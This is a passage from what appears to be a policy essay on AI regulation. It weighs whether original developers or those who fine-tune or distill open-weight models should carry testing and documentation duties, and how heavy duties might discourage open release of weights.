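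Hacker and Holweg give the clearest answer for distillation, because they treat a distilled model as a new model and the developer who distilled it as its provider. Williams and colleagues define a modifier as someone who changes another developer's model. This definition covers a distiller only if its student model started from an open-weight model, and only for the changes it made to that model. A distiller that trained its student from scratch has to test it only if the rules cover the student as an original model.

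### Cost, control and open weights

Hacker and Holweg apply a principle from the economics of law called the least-cost avoider, which says that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should have the duty to do so. They argue that this usually favours rules for original developers, because one company can then act instead of a thousand. Suppose a thorough biology test costs the original developer, A, $500,000, and 1,000 modifiers would otherwise each spend $20,000 on a worse one. Testing once saves $19.5 million. But under the same principle, the modifier B should test children's doses, since A would have to hire clinicians to do it, and then lawyers, engineers and teachers to test everyone else's versions.

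*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. The companies that customise models are often smaller and less technically skilled, but they work where the harm occurs. Giving all the duties to one party would therefore make it answer for things it can't know or control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the original developer can't complete an agent's risk assessment, because some risks depend on the tools and setting that someone else chooses later.

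Control is a good reason to give the modifier duties, since it chose the data, could have stopped the release, and can correct its own model page. Control is a weaker reason to make the modifier responsible for everything in the model, including dangerous knowledge that the original developer left in and did not disclose. A fair rule would probably make the modifier's duties depend partly on what the original developer has disclosed.

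The number of modifiers limits how much any rule can require of each one. Hugging Face gains around 3,000 models a day. If the maker of each model spent two working days on checks, that would occupy about 10,000 people full time. The real figure would be lower, because many uploads are compressed copies or don't generate text. An automatic refusal test needs only seconds of computing for a small model, so a law could require it of nearly everyone and reserve more intensive tests for a few.

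Even with the open-source exemptions, a two-person start-up that counts as a provider might spend more time preparing the documents listed in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) than checking whether its model is safe.

Heavier duties could also lead A to stop publishing weights. Meyers and colleagues warn that the AI Act may already discourage openness, because developers can't easily monitor what people do with an open model. Williams and colleagues have a similar concern about rules that encourage original developers to forbid modification. If fewer companies released weights, people like B would depend more on a handful of closed developers, who could change their prices or withdraw a model.

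Some duties on the original developer restrict the release of model weights more than others. Testing before release, leaving a safety margin and telling modifiers about known weaknesses all cost the developer money, but it can do them and still publish the weights. If the tests show that a modified version would be too dangerous, the developer should withhold them. But it could comply with a duty to monitor every copy only by keeping the model closed, even if the model had passed every test.
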